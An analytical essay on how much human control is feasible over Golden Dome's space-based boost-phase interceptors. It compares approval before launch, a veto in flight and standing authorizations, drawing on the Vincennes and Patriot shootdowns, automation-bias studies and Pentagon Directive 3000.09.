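An officer can press a button in thirty seconds, but the approval involves judgment only if the officer could learn or remember something in that time that would be a reason to refuse.

Much of what the officer needs to know is available beforehand. Governments usually announce space launches, partly to keep ships and aircraft away. An officer who knows that Russia is due to send astronauts into orbit at 14:05 can recognize that launch within a few seconds and refuse to fire. The officer can also start a shift knowing whether there is a crisis, which countries have moved missiles and which test ranges are active. The best argument for keeping a person in the loop, even when time is very short, is that a quick decision can draw on hours of preparation.

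New evidence is harder to get, because most of what appears on the officer's screen comes from the same software that recommends the shot. If the software has misclassified a sounding rocket as an intercontinental missile, that is what the officer sees. In 1979 the officers could check the display by asking the sensor stations, which took minutes. With no independent source, an officer would have to trust the software or refuse on instinct.

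The sensors may need the first 30 seconds to identify the missile. If the officer waits for the result and then considers it for another 30 seconds, the total is 60 seconds. In the schematic case, that means 4.8 times as many interceptors, instead of 1.9. For a salvo of ten Hwasong-18s, the simple formula would raise the constellation from 16,000 to 64,000, and allowing for acceleration would bring it to about 100,000. The officer could save some of that time by thinking while the sensors worked, but would still need a few seconds to take in the result.

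Training would probably determine many decisions made in 30 seconds. Rockets carry satellites into orbit several hundred times a year, while no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States. An officer trained to refuse unless the evidence is overwhelming would almost never shoot down a satellite launcher, but might fail to stop the first missile of a surprise attack. One trained to accept the software's recommendation unless something looked wrong would stop more missiles but catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Either officer could still catch an obvious error, such as a recommendation to fire at a televised satellite launch.

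### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, warned it repeatedly by radio and got no answer. Captain Will Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire, and his superior agreed. The ship fired two missiles on Rogers's authority about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

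Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to engage it. The ship's recordings showed the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told Rogers that it was descending toward them. Fogarty thought that stress might have played a major part, along with the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

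Human approval in the full sense did not prevent the mistake. Rogers had twice as long as the schematic case allows for a decision and an interceptor's flight combined. He also had a radio channel to the target, a superior who answered in time and a crew to check the display, all of which a boost-phase officer would lack.

The comparison has limits. Rogers was in a gun battle and believed that his ship was in danger, while an officer in Colorado might be on a quiet shift. His crew had to compare successive altitude readings to tell whether the plane was climbing, but modern software could show this directly. And in the same few minutes, David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, had correctly concluded that the aircraft was not a threat.

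The case weakens the assumption that a shot is safe because a person approved it, particularly if that person expects an attack and hears about the target from others who expect one too. Supporters of automation can fairly point out that the recorded data were right and the people were wrong. A machine programmed to consider the civilian code and the climb might not have fired, but one programmed to shoot at any unidentified aircraft that approached a warship and did not respond to its warnings would have killed the same passengers.

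A mistaken boost-phase shot would probably kill nobody on the rocket, but it could still be dangerous. The American Physical Society group notes that the response to a suspected North Korean attack might involve several interceptors, or perhaps dozens, and that any that missed would come down in China or Russia. An officer with 30 seconds to approve the intercept would also be deciding whether to accept that risk.

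### Approving a salvo

The American Physical Society group treats missiles launched within about three minutes of one another as a salvo, because the interceptors need roughly 200 seconds to move along their orbits and restore coverage. If North Korea launched ten missiles evenly over three minutes, one officer would have 18 seconds to decide on each. If it launched all ten at once and the system allowed 30 seconds for approval, the officer would have 3 seconds for each. If China launched 110 missiles at once from the silo field, the officer would have about a quarter of a second for each, or about half a second if the system allowed 60 seconds.

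The military could assign more officers. If ten officers each watched one missile, each would have the full 30 seconds. Covering 110 missiles would require 110 officers on duty at all times, or about 550 people at five per post. This would be unusual but possible. However, the officers would all depend on the same sensors and software, so a false picture like the one in 1979 would mislead them all at once. The software would also have to reassign interceptors whenever an officer refused a shot.

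A single approval for the whole raid makes more sense than a separate one for each intercept, and may be the most defensible approval anyone could give in the boost phase. Ten rockets rising within seconds of each other from known missile bases are very unlikely to be carrying satellites, so the evidence of an attack is much stronger than it would be for one rocket. The officer also makes one decision instead of ten, and can spend all 30 seconds on it.

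A single order to engage a whole raid would also count as having a human in the loop, provided that it covered particular missiles already on the officer's screen. The officer would have approved those engagements, even without studying each track. But the order would also cover any decoys or harmless rockets in the raid. The American Physical Society group lists decoy rockets, launched alongside the real missiles, among the countermeasures that North Korea could probably use. A constellation sized to have one interceptor within reach of each missile could waste many of its interceptors on decoys. Approving the tracks one at a time would hardly help, since nobody can identify a decoy in 3 seconds.

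A staggered attack is harder to approve as a group. If the ten missiles launch over three minutes, only one or two are in the air when the officer has to make the first decision. The officer can approve each new group as it appears, which adds a delay each time, or order the system to engage everything launched from those bases until further notice. That order would avoid the repeated delays, but it would cover missiles still on the ground, and no person would assess them before the system fired.

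## A human veto after the interceptor has been launched

If an officer only needs the power to stop an intercept, the system can fire automatically as soon as it has a firing solution, and the officer can call off the interceptor in flight. The time spent deciding does not reduce the interceptor's reach, so the constellation does not have to be larger to allow for it.

Most people in the field would call this officer a human "on the loop". General Zellman, the deputy commander of Space Command, has suggested that the speed of decisions may require "a man on the loop", according to The War Zone's *U.S. Must Fuse Missile Warning And Defense To Defeat Future Threats*. But *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from JAPCC, a military think tank accredited by NATO, uses the terms differently. In that paper, a person on the loop controls only the planning, and a person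 in the loop can start or stop the automation. An official who followed that usage could call a system with only a human veto "human-in-the-loop".

### Firing before the track is good

A veto would matter even more if interceptors left earlier than the physicists' timeline assumes. William Priedhorsky of Los Alamos and James Wells, both members of the American Physical Society group, simulated such a defense in *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies* (2026). They report that an interceptor can usefully leave as soon as the system has identified a threat, before it has determined the missile's precise path, and then receive continual corrections to the meeting point. They conclude that launching this early could substantially reduce the number of interceptors the defense needs.

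Their abstract gives no launch time or constellation size, but under the square law, launching interceptors earlier could reduce the number needed. In the schematic case, an interceptor that launches at 45 seconds instead of 60 has 125 seconds to fly, and the constellation can be about 23 percent smaller. If it launches at 30 seconds, when satellites first detect a solid-fuel missile, the reduction is about 38 percent. For a salvo of ten Hwasong-18s, launching at 30 seconds instead of 45 would reduce the American Physical Society's estimate of 16,000 interceptors to roughly 12,000, after allowing for the time they need to accelerate.

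These savings depend on the interceptor being able to correct its course without using much of its maneuvering capability. If the meeting point is 50 km from the first estimate, an interceptor with 100 seconds left needs a sideways speed of 0.5 km/s. With 20 seconds left it needs 2.5 km/s, which is all the maneuvering capability that Wright assumes the kill vehicle has. An ordinary solid-fuel motor burns at nearly full thrust until it is empty. At 15 g, it would bring an interceptor to 4.4 km/s in about 30 seconds, so one fired 30 seconds after the missile's launch would burn out at about 60 seconds, just as the track was becoming useful.

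Priedhorsky and Wells therefore require a motor whose thrust can vary over a wide range. The interceptor could start gently in roughly the right direction and save most of its fuel until the target's path was clearer. A gentle start loses some of the distance gained by launching early, but the abstract doesn't quantify the loss.

The idea of firing early and correcting later predates their study. The National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) discussed a proposal to detect launches almost instantly, without waiting for data from infrared satellites, and fire at once toward a nominal point. The interceptor would correct its course as better data arrived, coasting if necessary before igniting its third stage. The Council objected to firing this early, but its analysis is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't check whether a throttleable motor would change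 its conclusion.

Priedhorsky and Wells also leave the large problem of detecting a launch early and reliably for later work. Their abstract covers reach, cost and detection, and does not mention a human decision before or after the interceptor is launched. Combining early launch with a veto is an inference from their work, but a natural one, because a system that fires on less evidence will fire at more harmless rockets, and someone or something has to call those interceptors back.

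### A hundred seconds in the schematic case

In the schematic case, the interceptor launches at 60 seconds and hits the missile at 170. If a stop order can work as late as 160 seconds, an officer has up to 100 seconds to veto the intercept, but would have no time to decide if the same launch required approval.

Ten seconds should be enough for the interceptor to respond to a veto. Wright's kill vehicle can accelerate sideways at 15 g, which would move it more than a kilometer off course in four seconds. That leaves six seconds for the order to travel through relays and computers. The maneuver would use about 0.6 km/s of the kill vehicle's 2.5 km/s of available velocity change, so the designers would have to reserve that much until the end, or program the vehicle to stop homing and count on a miss.

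The 100 seconds is a maximum. An interceptor that starts closer arrives sooner, which shortens the time for a veto:

| Distance to the meeting point | Flight time at 4 km/s | Time to approve before launch | Time to veto if fired at 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 km | 110 s | 0 s | 100 s |
| 320 km | 80 s | 30 s | 70 s |
| 200 km | 50 s | 60 s | 40 s |
| 100 km | 25 s | 85 s | 15 s |

In every row, the time for approval and the time for a veto add up to 100 seconds. A veto therefore helps most with the distant interceptors, for which approval is impossible. With a nearby interceptor, the system could wait and time the hit for 170 seconds, so the officer would have until 160 seconds to veto it, whichever interceptor was in reach. But a late hit leaves no time for a second attempt, so commanders might prefer to use the nearby interceptor immediately.

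Fast-burning missiles leave less time for a veto. If the defense had to hit a missile by 90 seconds and still fired at 60, the last usable veto order would come at 80 seconds, so the officer would have 20 seconds to give it.

### What the extra time reveals

An officer with a veto can use evidence that arrives after the interceptor is launched. The missile's first stage burns out while a veto is still possible, which helps identify the type of rocket. The missile's direction also becomes clearer, which can help distinguish a test from an attack. North Korea has usually tested its intercontinental missiles on very steep paths that end in the sea near Japan, and a steep climb should be obvious well before 160 seconds. Russia often fires test missiles east from Plesetsk toward Kamchatka, while a missile bound for the United States would head roughly north.

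Radar may provide an independent check. A ground radar can detect a missile at an altitude of 7 km only from within about 300 km. A solid-fuel missile reaches an altitude of 100 km roughly two minutes after launch, and radar can then detect it from about 1,100 km away. American radars in Japan could confirm a launch from North Korea at that point, with some 40 seconds left for a veto, but they could not do the same for launches from missile fields deep inside China.

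Other doubts would remain after the deadline. Satellites bound for polar orbits also head north from Plesetsk. At 160 seconds, the missile in the schematic case is still too slow to reach even Alaska. By Wright's figures, it becomes fast enough only about 12 seconds before burnout. As long as a veto was possible, the officer would see a predicted impact point short of the United States, whether the rocket was an attack or a test. A ground-based crew that waits until the engines stop can see where the warhead is going.

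The National Research Council expected a person in a boost-phase defense to do little more than confirm that the system seemed to be working. A veto allows a somewhat larger role, because an officer could notice that the rocket was climbing too steeply, or learn that a radar had detected nothing where the satellites reported a missile.

### What it costs to call an interceptor back

The officer can stop the intercept but can't recover the interceptor, which has left behind the part of the satellite that supplied its power and has burned much of its fuel. At the Congressional Budget Office's average of $22 million per satellite, replacements for 30 mistaken launches a year would cost about $660 million. If the officer refused to approve a launch, the interceptor would stay in orbit and wouldn't need to be replaced.

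A veto after launch also leaves an interceptor to dispose of. If it added 4 km/s to its forward orbital speed of almost 8 km/s, it would be fast enough to escape the Earth's gravity. If it fired backward, it would fall into the atmosphere, and pieces might reach the ground.

Launching an interceptor leaves a gap in the constellation, and the size of the gap depends on how the constellation is arranged. Booz Allen's original design put five interceptors at each position, so four would remain. When Wright spreads the same 2,000 interceptors evenly, some places have only one within reach. The American Physical Society group estimates that others move into place within about 200 seconds, but the empty position comes around again on every orbit until a replacement arrives.

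An attacker could exploit this. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *24 Space-Based Missile Defense Satellites Cannot Defend Against ICBMs*, which criticizes a much smaller constellation, notes that an enemy can track the satellites and launch through the gaps. Against a system that fires automatically, the enemy could also create a gap by launching a cheap rocket, waiting for the interceptor to leave, and launching the real missile within 200 seconds. The officer might recognize the decoy and veto the intercept, but the interceptor would already have left.

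Other countries might see the launch too. Russia, for example, has satellites and radars for detecting missiles, and its officers could see an American weapon accelerate toward a Russian rocket. They could not see the veto, because an interceptor that turns away at 160 seconds looks much like one that tried to hit and missed. American officials could hardly explain the difference to the Russian government in less than two minutes. A veto still greatly reduces the harm from a mistake, since the rocket and any astronauts on board survive, but Russia might believe that the United States had attacked it.

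### If the order does not arrive

A veto works only if the order reaches a small vehicle moving at several kilometers per second. Early-launch interceptors would need a radio link anyway for updates in flight, and the same link could carry a command to stop. Wright warns that local jamming could severely disrupt a constellation that depends so much on communication.

The technology for destroying a missile by command after launch is familiar. *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure* reports that controllers at Vandenberg destroyed an unarmed Minuteman III shortly after its launch in July 2011, when a malfunction took it outside preset limits. But they were sending commands to their own test missile over their own range, and nobody was trying to interfere.

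Nuclear missiles on duty have no device for disabling them in flight. Amida, a company that wants a way to disable them, says on its page *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that this is deliberate, because an enemy might send the signal itself. The same worry applies to interceptors, because making a stop order easier to receive also gives the enemy more chance of forging it. Strong authentication would make forgery harder, but it could also cause the interceptor to reject a genuine order that arrived late or damaged.

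Under an ordinary veto, the intercept goes ahead if the link fails, the officer hesitates or nobody is watching. Engineers could reverse this by programming the interceptor to turn away unless it received a "continue" order by 160 seconds. Many of the Navy's SM-2 missiles have long worked in a similar way, for technical reasons. They home in on the ship's radar beam reflected off the target, so they will probably miss if the crew switches the beam off.

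A "continue" order would let the interceptor launch at once and keep its full reach, as a veto would, but would still require a person's approval before it struck. Jamming that blocked the order would then protect the attacking missile. Commanders might accept this in peacetime but not in a war, which would fit General Guetlein's range of settings. He has not said publicly that the program is considering such an order. It also would not be human-in-the-loop control in the strict sense, because the system would already have fired a weapon without permission.

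### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A stop order does little good if supervisors rarely recognize when to give it. The best-known evidence is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found several causes: the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked a connection to the wider network. The crew had about one minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

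The Tornado case is a failure of approval, because the crew chose to fire. But one of the inquiry's findings supports a veto after launch. The investigators thought that if the crew had delayed, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. That evidence was only moments away, so a weapon that people could recall during a long flight would have given them a chance to use it.

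Automatic fire played a larger part on April 2, when Patriot missiles destroyed a Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the unit was keeping its launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado shootdown, but the system remained in automatic mode. An officer who believed a missile was coming ordered the launchers to be made ready. Once they were, the system fired without further orders.

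Those soldiers had a safeguard and removed it without intending to fire. Golden Dome's supervisors could make a similar mistake if commanders could change the automation setting during an attack. An officer who thinks the system needs approval to fire will not hurry to veto a shot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published its summary in 2005. It described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks that engineers had designed Patriot to counter, but in Iraq there were few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended that operators be more involved and have more control.

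The Board also thought Patriot had defended well against missiles. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and the Board judged eight of the intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very reliable system could be expected to make a few.

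### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In a 1998 simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave airline pilots a false warning of an engine fire while other instruments showed a normal engine. All the pilots who faced the warning shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

An experiment published in 2024 by Colin Holbrook and colleagues more closely resembles the decision to fire. In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw images of enemies and allies, then classified a target and decided whether to attack it. A robot then gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. They were civilians working from a brief memory of ambiguous pictures,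 so their self-doubt was partly reasonable. An officer with only seconds of satellite data might have similar doubts.

Expertise may help people avoid trusting a machine too much. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with a little knowledge of artificial intelligence were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew more. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues is less encouraging. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in artificial intelligence, cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those whose advice was correct, even though they were using their own professional knowledge and had minutes for each case.

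None of these experiments tested a veto over a weapon in flight. A closer comparison is a 2002 study by Heath Ruff and colleagues in which people supervised simulated drones. Software that needed their consent had some advantages over software that acted unless they stopped it.

A supervisor who judges independently of the software could prevent many more mistaken intercepts than one who usually agrees with it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 300 harmless rocket launches a year and the system wrongly fires at one in a thousand. It would make such a mistake about once every three years. If supervisors caught nine in ten of the mistakes, an interceptor would hit a harmless rocket about once in 33 years. If they caught only a third, it would happen about once in five years.

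### How far the experience carries over to orbit

Supporters of automation can reply that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have had automatic modes under human supervision for decades, and that ships carry Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself. Despite the accidents, no military has abandoned these systems, because a crew that approved every shot against a fast missile could lose the ship.

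Their record also suggests that organizations can supervise automation well or badly. In a 2024 paper, Kahn and two colleagues at Georgetown University found that the Army had leaned toward trusting the machine with Patriot, while the Navy treated Aegis more as an instrument of the captain's judgment. The Navy's approach did not prevent the cruiser USS Gettysburg from shooting down an F/A-18 from its own carrier group in December 2024.

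In some ways, supervising interceptors in orbit would be easier than supervising Patriot missiles. No friendly aircraft fly where the intercepts would happen. About one rocket a day goes into orbit, compared with the thousands of sorties in Iraq, so a supervisor could prepare for each announced launch. The supervisor would also have much longer to recall an interceptor than a Patriot missile, which often flies for only seconds.

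But the existing systems owe much of their reliability to practice. Patriot crews have tracked many aircraft and shot down real missiles, whereas Golden Dome's officers would watch hundreds of harmless launches and, with luck, never see an attack. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the Patriot accidents for the Army, has argued that people are poorly suited to watching a reliable system for a rare failure. After years of quiet shifts, an officer could be skilled at recognizing satellite launches but unprepared for an attack.

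The experience therefore supports a veto mainly for a single launch outside a crisis, when the officer knows what to expect and has one decision to make, and much less for a large attack. With 100 seconds to decide, the officer would have 10 seconds per missile if ten rose together and less than a second per missile if 110 did. In the larger attack, the officer could realistically only stop every interceptor at once. That order would be right if the attack existed only in the software, as in 1979. But the officers on duty that day needed six to eight minutes to be sure, and a boost-phase veto would have expired long before then.

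## Standing authorization given before an attack

A standing authorization takes no decision time during an attack because people set the conditions for firing beforehand. In the schematic case, the interceptor leaves at 60 seconds with its full reach, and the constellation needs no additional interceptors. How well people control the interceptors depends on what the order contains and how much of it the system can check within a minute of launch.

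### What the order must specify

The Pentagon has published no such order for Golden Dome. A workable one would need terms like these, with invented examples:

| Term | Example | What the system knows at about 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Launch area | North Korean territory | The launch site, fairly precisely |
| Trajectory | A path that could lead to the United States | A rough heading at best |
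| Type of rocket | Long-range missile | Uncertain until the first stage burns out, at about 75 seconds |
| Number of missiles | One, or at least three within a minute | Only the missiles that satellites have already detected |
| Exclusions | Announced space launches | The announcements, if the software has the list |
| Alert level | Only after the President declares a crisis | The level that people have set |
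| Duration | 72 hours | The time remaining |
| Limit on shots | Ten interceptors, then a person must renew | The number fired |
| Revocation | By the head of Northern Command or a deputy | A revocation, if the message got through |

People set most of the terms that the system can check reliably. The system can also identify the launch site, because a missile climbs almost straight up at first, but it can't determine the target. In the schematic case, the missile is still too slow to reach Alaska at 160 seconds, so an order that required a predicted impact in the United States would never permit a boost-phase shot. The order would have to accept circumstantial evidence. For example, it might permit fire at an unannounced rocket that seems to be long-range and has risen from a listed area during a crisis.

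Requiring several missiles would strengthen the evidence of an attack, since countries hardly ever launch three satellites within a minute, but it would delay the response. If the third missile leaves 60 seconds after the first, satellites detect it about 30 seconds later, when the first has been flying for 90 seconds. An interceptor aimed at the first missile then has 80 seconds left and a reach of 320 km, the same as if an officer had taken 30 seconds to approve the shot. An attacker who fired only one or two missiles would never trigger the system.

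The launch area probably matters most, because it determines how many harmless rockets the rule applies to. The program could run the software for years without connecting it to weapons and count how often it would have fired by mistake, but this would be a slow way to prove it safe. By a statistical rule of thumb, if no error occurs in *n* trials, we can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After three years with 300 harmless launches a year and no errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in 300 launches, or one mistaken shot a year. Showing that mistakes would happen less than once in 30 years would take 27,000 launches without an error, or 90 years of testing.

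If the order covered only areas with five harmless launches a year, an error rate of one in 300 would produce a mistake about once every 60 years. Software accurate enough for watching North Korea might therefore make far too many mistakes if it were used to watch Russian and Chinese spaceports.

The order also needs a way to end. If the satellites store the authorization on board, they can keep working after an enemy jams their links, but a commander can't withdraw it while the links are jammed. An expiry time would limit this danger. If the authorization lapsed every six hours unless somebody renewed it, the satellites would stay armed for at most six hours after losing contact. An enemy trying to disarm them would have to jam their links for up to six hours.

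A limit on shots has a similar drawback. If the software showed a false attack like the one on NORAD's screens in 1979, a limit of ten interceptors would keep the system from launching hundreds. But in a real attack by a hundred missiles, the system would also stop after ten and wait for a person to authorize more.

### Surprise attacks and the peacetime setting

If a crisis with North Korea developed slowly, the President's advisers could debate the terms for firing interceptors automatically before anyone increased General Guetlein's adjustable setting. Diplomats could ask other countries to postpone launches that might look like attacks. Commanders could lower the setting once the danger had passed.

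A surprise attack would begin while the system was on its peacetime setting. If no officer approved the first shot in time, the boost-phase layer could fire only if someone had already authorized it to fire automatically. With that authorization in place, the layer would not have been "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime.

Raising the setting after the first launch would help only against later missiles. Suppose an enemy launches solid-fuel missiles evenly over three minutes, and commanders switch to automatic fire three minutes after the first launch, which would be quick. Interceptors would have their full reach only against missiles launched in the last minute. Against those launched in the first minute, their reach would be less than 200 km, or zero. The midcourse layer would still benefit, because its weapons can act during most of the missiles' 20-minute coast.

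Guetlein wants the first stage, due in 2028, to defend against decapitation and rogue-state attacks. These could come with very different amounts of warning:

| Attack | Likely warning before launch | Could leaders raise the setting first? |
|---|---|---|
| Decapitation strike from a submarine near the coast | Perhaps none | Only if they already expected an attack |
| North Korean attack during a war | Days or weeks | Yes |
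| Single North Korean missile in peacetime | Little or none | Probably not |
| Single Chinese missile during a crisis over Taiwan | Warning of the crisis, but perhaps not of the missile | Yes, but with a risk of hitting a harmless Chinese rocket |
| Accidental or unauthorized launch | None | Only by coincidence |

Guetlein called the decapitation attack "coercive", which could imply that threats would come first, but the attacker would have a strong reason to strike before the United States raised its setting. The people who might raise it are also likely targets, so somebody outside Washington would need authority to change it.

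A submarine launch near the American coast is also one of the easier cases for a standing authorization. Hardly anyone launches satellites from the open western Atlantic, and the Navy knows about its own missile tests, so a rule covering those waters would rarely apply to a harmless rocket. Intercepting the missile is harder, because a missile that has to fly only 2,000 km can shut down its engines sooner, and at a lower altitude, than an intercontinental one. An interceptor in orbit might not reach it in time.

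In CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In*, a speaker worried about a "rogue shot", a single missile that China might fire to test American resolve during an invasion of Taiwan. Commanders would probably have raised the setting by then. But a rule that required several incoming missiles before interceptors could fire would let this one through, while a rule that allowed fire at any Chinese rocket could start the wider war that the United States was trying to avoid.

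The 2028 stage relies on existing systems, so automatic fire from orbit would mostly become a problem after that. But according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, Guetlein said in April that the program had "completely gotten the entire architecture approved". The approval may have covered rules for changing the setting, but if so, they are secret.

### The questions Gopalaswamy and Dant put

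In their October 2026 essay in The Space Review, Gopalaswamy and Dant compare the adjustable setting to a slider and ask who moves it, who decides that a threat has accelerated, and which engagements the system then carries out by itself and which it refuses. They also ask what happens when a track could be a launch or a debris event, or when an adversary has learned what moves the slider.

Their last question, which may be the hardest, is how an adversary could exploit the system's settings. It could stage a crisis, wait for commanders to switch the system to automatic, and launch cheap rockets to use up interceptors. It could also launch a real satellite unannounced and let the United States publicly destroy it. To keep the system on its peacetime setting, an adversary could stage alarms until American commanders stopped reacting. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before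 it attacked Israel in October 1973, and by then Israeli intelligence had grown used to them.

Secrecy would help only partly. The United States would want other countries to know which launch areas were dangerous during a crisis, so that they kept harmless rockets on the ground, but it would want to hide how many missiles would trigger the system. A foreign government could still learn a lot by launching a few rockets and watching the response.

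Gopalaswamy and Dant ask these questions as supporters of Golden Dome, which they call "the right program." They regard its compressed three-year timetable as an advantage and think that only a defense with sensors and a first layer of interceptors in orbit can engage missiles early enough to matter. Their questions are therefore harder to dismiss as an attempt to stop the program. But they write from inside the industry, and part of their remedy is for the government to hire a neutral contractor to integrate the decision software. They say the companies that could do that work are waiting for the requirement. Their commercial interest is a reason to examine the remedy separately, but it doesn't weaken the questions.

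### Why a siren differs from an interceptor

Gopalaswamy and Dant use Israel's civil-defense alerts as their model, but several conditions that make automatic sirens acceptable are absent when a machine fires a weapon.

A government can correct a false alert. On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly told people that a missile was on its way, which caused panic until the agency sent a correction to their phones 38 minutes later. But an interceptor in the schematic case hits its target 110 seconds after it leaves the satellite, and a correction after that cannot undo the rocket's destruction.

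People who hear a siren can also decide how to respond, whether by looking at the sky, calling a relative or ignoring it. If a government sets a low threshold for sirens, the harm from false alarms falls on its own citizens, who also get the protection. False alarms that launch interceptors harm another country, which did not agree to the threshold and may retaliate.

The two systems also differ in their evidence, and only a small part of Israel's experience with real launches would carry over to Golden Dome. The speaker at the CSIS event said American warning crews had become much more practiced over the past ten years because missile attacks had become normal. Their records could help train Golden Dome's software to recognize missiles. But those attacks have mostly involved shorter-range missiles in wars that everyone knew about, so they are of little use for learning to recognize an isolated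 intercontinental attack in peacetime.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

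The think tank CNAS (2023) notes that the Pentagon left this phrase unchanged when it revised the directive in 2023, and that the phrase has been central to the American position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association observed that the directive does not explain what level is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up such ambiguities. The vague wording leaves room for a standing authorization, since a commander who chooses its terms exercises judgment over the use of force.

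The directive defines a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a general class of targets does not. A semi-autonomous weapon could therefore carry out an order to engage ten missiles already on an officer's screen, but an order to engage any long-range missile rising from North Korea would require an autonomous one. The directive's rules for autonomous weapons also cover any weapon that has both modes, so interceptors that could switch between them would come under those rules even if a person approved every shot in peacetime.

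Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before the military puts them into use. The officials must verify that the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area commanders intended, and that it stops or asks for human input if it can't. Limits on launch area and duration would meet part of this requirement. The weapon must also work in realistic tests against an adversary who adapts. Such tests are much harder to arrange for a boost-phase defense than for a gun on a ship.

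Weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or very large attacks are exempt from the full review if an operator supervises them. The weapon need not be near the base, so Golden Dome's lawyers might try to use the exemption for interceptors that protect military headquarters in the United States. But the exemption covers only "local defense", and a shot at a missile over Siberia is hard to describe that way. The operator must also be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, which for an interceptor in orbit would require a reliable way to order it to stop in flight. The interceptors should probably go through the full review.

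Outsiders may never learn how the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons applies to Golden Dome interceptors. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Guetlein reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The general policy on human judgment would still apply after a waiver.

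These rules may already have changed. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to June 5, 2026, which put the deadline at September 3. It also argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to shot as a weapon system. That would matter for Golden Dome because the software that applies a standing authorization would be on the ground or spread across many satellites, not just in the interceptor.

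Congress set a stricter rule in December 1987, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative was planning a similar shield. It prohibited federal agencies from developing command systems that would let boost-phase defenses fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Congress has rewritten missile defense law many times since, so the prohibition may no longer be in force. If it still applies, the Pentagon would have to argue that signing an order days or years before an attack counts as an affirmative decision to fire.

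In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to envision systems in which artificial intelligence initiates actions and people monitor them, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's artificial intelligence does not select or strike targets by itself. That assurance goes further than anything Guetlein has said, though the official was describing present practice, not Golden Dome. If it applied to interceptors in orbit, it would rule out a standing authorization unless signing one counted as being in the loop.

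### Earlier delegations of authority

Gopalaswamy and Dant write that nuclear command has dealt with questions of authority for 70 years and resolved them through doctrine and law. "Resolved" overstates it, but a president has authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. In 1956 President Eisenhower authorized air defense commanders to use them against attacking aircraft over the United States and its approaches without asking him first. Fighters soon carried the Genie, a nuclear rocket for destroying bombers. In 1959 Eisenhower went further and issued secret instructions that let senior commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach the President.

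These orders addressed a problem that Golden Dome also faces, a surprise attack that moves faster than the chain of command. In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser in the next administration, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate commander who faced a major Soviet action and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war. Presidents kept some form of the delegation for years.

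A more recent case involved NORAD, which would help to operate Golden Dome. On September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney did not authorize fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners until after the last of the four had crashed, and the order did not reach the pilots over Washington. Later that month, the Pentagon let two Air Force generals order a shootdown if there was no time to reach anyone more senior.

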